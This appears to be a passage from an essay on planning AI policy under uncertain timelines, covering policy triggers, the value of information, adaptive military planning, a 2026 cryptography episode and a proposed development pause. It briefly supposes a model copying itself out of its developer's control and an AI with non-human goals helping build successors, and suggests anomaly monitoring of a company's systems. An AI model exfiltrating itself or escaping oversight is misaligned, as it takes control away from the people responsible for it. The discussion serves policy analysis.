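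They also warn against treating these indicators as trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks whose designers expected them to last for years, but policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what it means when AI reaches it. The warning is sensible, but a trigger that only calls for a meeting can be too weak, because officials who can reinterpret every signal may never act.

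A trigger can also come too late. Suppose a government wants new rules in force before AI can complete projects that take a person six months, or about 1,000 working hours. Passing the rules takes 18 months, and the length of project that AI can complete doubles every four months. If the government starts on the rules when AI can complete a three-week project of 120 hours, AI will reach six-month projects about a year later, and the rules will be about six months late. If officials check AI's progress only once a year, the rules could be as much as 18 months late. To have the rules in force on time, officials would need to monitor progress continuously and set the trigger at about 44 hours, roughly one working week.

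An earlier trigger gives more time but also more false alarms. Another solution is to do the slow work first. If a legislature had already drafted and debated the rules, it might need only six months after the signal, and the three-week trigger would be early enough. Sarma and colleagues make this point about unemployment insurance and retraining, which take years of legislation and administration to set up. They consider annual reviews too slow if transformative AI might arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time. The most useful indicator, how much AI speeds up AI research, is visible mostly inside the leading companies, which have commercial reasons not to share it.

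Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set capability thresholds that require stronger safeguards, and have promised to withhold a model if the safeguards aren't ready, according to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026). But each policy covers one company and treats each type of hazard separately. Mengesha considers a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself. No current policy has an explicit trigger or response for such a case, so companies and governments might first discuss it during a crisis.

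Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans stating what they would do, at what threshold and with what resources. They could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. The registry could reveal, for example, that two companies each expect the other to stop first. Companies may resist it because firm commitments reduce their freedom to respond to competitors. Badly chosen thresholds would also cause problems, since false alarms make people stop taking the system seriously and missed alarms let harm build up.

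A plan with triggers is worth making if the signal comes early enough, somebody trustworthy can observe it, and the response is ready. The water agency could check every five years because its problem would develop over decades. AI policymakers have much less time, so they have to do more of the preparation before the signal comes.

### Paying for better information

Information is worth paying for only if it might change a decision. At a 20% chance of early arrival, the government's best choice was B, worth 4.8. If it could learn the date in advance, it would choose A when AI was going to arrive early and B when it wasn't. The expected value would then be

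0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8

so perfect information is worth 2. Now suppose the government's forecasters are overconfident and put the chance of early arrival at 2%. By the same calculation, perfect information appears to be worth only 0.2. The government would decide against research that is worth ten times as much as it thinks.

*The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) argues that this mistake is common because experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. It cites a study of physical constants such as the speed of light. If the scientists' stated margins of error had been accurate, about 2% of new measurements would have been more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old ones. The actual share was between 10% and 40%.

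Forecasts of energy demand were worse. Hammitt and Shlyakhter analysed 382 forecasts, made between 1983 and 1987, of American energy use in 1990. They assumed that each published range had a 68% chance of containing the true value, and measured losses by the square of the error. Under these assumptions, perfect information was worth 668 times as much as it would have been if the ranges were accurate and errors followed a normal distribution. Without the 67 forecasts that missed by more than ten standard deviations, the ratio fell to about 15.

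The figure of 668 depends heavily on squaring the errors, which makes a few huge mistakes dominate the total. It also depends on assuming that each range had a 68% chance of being right, because the forecasters hadn't given a probability. The ratio of 15 is more informative about an ordinary forecast, but it excludes the mistakes that might matter most to someone building a power station.

Overconfidence can make research look either less or more valuable than it is. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give an example of the second case that fits a programme designed for one particular date. Let θ be the difference between the actual date and the expected one, in units of a few years. The programme's net benefit is 1 − θ² and the net benefit of doing nothing is zero, so the programme is worthwhile only if AI arrives within one unit of the expected date. The forecaster considers every θ between −s and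 s equally likely. If s is above about 1.7, doing nothing is the better choice without more information, and perfect information is worth 2/(3s), which is 0.33 when s is 2 and 0.17 when s is 4. A forecaster who thinks s is 2 when it should be 4 would therefore overvalue research, because wider uncertainty makes the date less likely to fall in the narrow period where the programme would help.

Such cases are less typical. If the payoffs rise or fall in proportion to the uncertain quantity, as they roughly do in many decisions about risk, greater uncertainty makes information more valuable. Hammitt and Shlyakhter name four things to consider before buying it:

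- how uncertain the quantity is
- how much the research would reduce the uncertainty
- how likely the result is to change the decision, and how much would be gained
- how much the decision depends on this quantity compared with others

One example is a solvent that companies once used to decaffeinate coffee. The cancer risk depended on how much coffee people drank, how much solvent was in it and how strongly the solvent caused cancer. The last was by far the most uncertain, and perfect information about it was worth four times as much as perfect information about the amount of solvent in coffee. But real studies of how strongly the solvent caused cancer were so imprecise that research on the amount in coffee was worth about a hundred times more.

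The most important uncertainty about AI may be whether a superhuman AI would turn on its developers, but a year of research might barely change anyone's estimate. How fast AI is accelerating research inside a company matters less, but people with access can measure it. METR's study of Anthropic led several forecasters to move their dates forward by years, and a government choosing between options A, B and C might well have changed its decision too. Independent studies like this are probably among the cheapest ways to improve AI policy.

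Research has to finish in time to inform decisions. A two-year study of whether AI will arrive within two years would end only when the answer was already known. When the danger may be close, the government can start the most urgent preparations and do the research at the same time.

### Planning for predictions to fail

Hedging, stress tests and triggers all still depend on someone listing possible futures in advance. Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, argues in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) that military planners should go further and assume that their long-term predictions will be wrong. He points out that in 1990 American defence planners did not foresee the break-up of the Soviet Union, the end of Japan's rapid growth, an attack like that of 11 September 2001, or the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

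Danzig doesn't think better forecasting can solve the problem. If intelligence officers predict that a country will build a nuclear weapon, their superiors want to know when, how many and on what missiles. Each success leads to a harder question, until the forecasters fail. Dates are especially hard to predict. Europeans had discussed the possibility of a great war for decades before 1914, but bond prices hardly fell in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Danzig thinks it is good practice to consider several scenarios, but that the future will often be outside all of them.

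He recommends five changes to how the military buys equipment:

- make decisions faster, but leave some of them until later in a project
- build factories that can switch products quickly
- prefer equipment that people can adapt to new uses
- buy more equipment with a short life
- support competing approaches to the same problem

Engineers designed the Abrams tank to fight other tanks in central Germany, and it was too heavy for most bridges in the developing world. The B-52 bomber, which Danzig describes as essentially a flying box, has carried weapons and done jobs that its designers could not have imagined. Slow decisions also lead to deaths. Roadside bombs caused between 50% and 80% of American deaths in Iraq from summer 2005 to spring 2008, but the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles that could withstand them.

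Danzig's most useful example of dealing with unlisted possibilities concerns biological attacks. Detectors look for a fixed list of germs in the air, but an attacker can modify a germ or make a new one, so adding more germs to the list doesn't solve the problem. Danzig suggests testing the blood of police officers and firefighters as they come off shift, to see whether unusual numbers of them are becoming infected. Any successful attack has to make people ill, so testers don't need to know in advance which germ to look for. The same approach could help with AI. A company that tests its models only for known kinds of misbehaviour could also watch for unexplained changes in its own computers, accounts and data.

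A critic could reply that an organisation that prepares for every threat spreads its money too thinly to protect against any of them. Suppose it has $100 million and faces 20 threats, and protection against each costs at least $25 million. Dividing the money equally gives each threat $5 million and protects against none, while concentrating it could protect against up to four. Danzig's approach avoids this problem only when a single measure helps against many threats, as the blood tests would. Adaptable equipment also has a drawback, since a general-purpose aircraft will usually lose to a specialised one in the kind of fight the specialised aircraft was designed for. Danzig accepts that specialised equipment is better where planners can predict the need.

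In a later study for the Center for a New American Security, which had also published Danzig's report, Kathryn McNabb Cochran and Gregory Tozzi called the choice between predicting and adapting a "false dichotomy", according to Nextgov's *The future of prediction in an unpredictable world* (2017). But Danzig himself wanted people to keep improving their forecasts while preparing for them to fail. He thought the Pentagon spent far too much on improving forecasts and almost nothing on preparing for them to fail.

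### A defence built for a different threat

Events in December 2026 test these ideas. Much of the cryptography that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so the American standards agency NIST had published new standards based on different mathematics. Many organisations planned to phase them in before such a computer existed.

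The threat then came from somewhere else. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The weaknesses had always been in the underlying mathematics. They did not affect the new standards, and the companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) likewise concluded that a collapse of online security did not appear imminent.

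The standards designed to resist quantum computers thus also escaped a threat from mathematics that AI discovered. Anyone who had planned only for quantum computers would not have listed this possibility, but the preparation still worked. Like Danzig's blood tests, the new standards protected against more than one cause of failure, because replacing the vulnerable mathematics helps no matter who or what breaks it.

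The preparation was much less successful on timing. Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems to new cryptography several years later, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They could speed up because the standards, which took years to design, already existed. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the companies are also restricting access to the research, which should give others more time to switch. However, switching does not protect messages that attackers have already recorded under the old cryptography, and they may be able to read them later.

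There was also some luck, because AI might have found a weakness in the new mathematics first, and then an early switch would have made things worse. Anthropic has recently published papers on lattices, the field of mathematics behind several of the new standards, though the companies describe the December weaknesses as unrelated. A more cautious design would combine old and new cryptography, so that an attacker had to break both, and would make either one easy to replace. We also can't tell from this one success how often preparing for one danger protects against another.

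### Backing a strong forecast

Sometimes the evidence is strong enough to justify concentrating effort on one future. Lifland and colleagues think this applies to AI now. After concluding in November that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027, they called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development of the most advanced systems. Ideally, they would like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

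They gave two main reasons. The first was that companies are not on track to ensure that an AI able to replace their researchers shares human goals, and if an AI without those goals helped build its successors, people would be in an extremely bad position. They also thought China could probably steal the method for training the AI, and perhaps the finished system.

A forecast of early arrival is only part of this argument. Suppose a pause costs 1 in delayed benefits. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs 100, and a pause would prevent half of such disasters. All these figures are invented. At a 60% chance of arrival in 2027, the expected benefit of the pause is

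0.60 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 100 = 3

which is three times the cost. The pause remains worthwhile unless the chance of arrival falls below 20%, so the forecasters could be badly wrong about the date and still be right about the policy. But if the pause would prevent only one disaster in ten, because some companies or countries ignored it, the benefit falls to 0.6 and the pause isn't worth its cost. On these figures, whether other developers would join matters at least as much as the exact forecast.

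Critics of a pause can point to other drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that hasty regulation can favour large companies over small ones, hold back useful defences and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. They also note that people can use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of precaution. If a pause begins in 2027 and the expected danger doesn't appear, people may be less willing to accept a second pause when one is needed.

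The group's August forecast missed the speed-up that METR reported, so its November forecast could be wrong too. But the August error made the situation seem less urgent than it was, and waiting for a more reliable model would itself be a bet that AI research won't be automated soon.

Someone who gives arrival in 2027 only a 10% chance could reject an immediate pause and still help to make one possible. Governments could agree now on how to check that data centres had stopped training new systems, and on which evidence would start a pause. That would cost much less than stopping, and it would still be useful if the technology arrived later. Such a plan is less useful to someone who accepts the November forecast unless it is ready within months, because two years of negotiations would end after the event they were meant to prevent.
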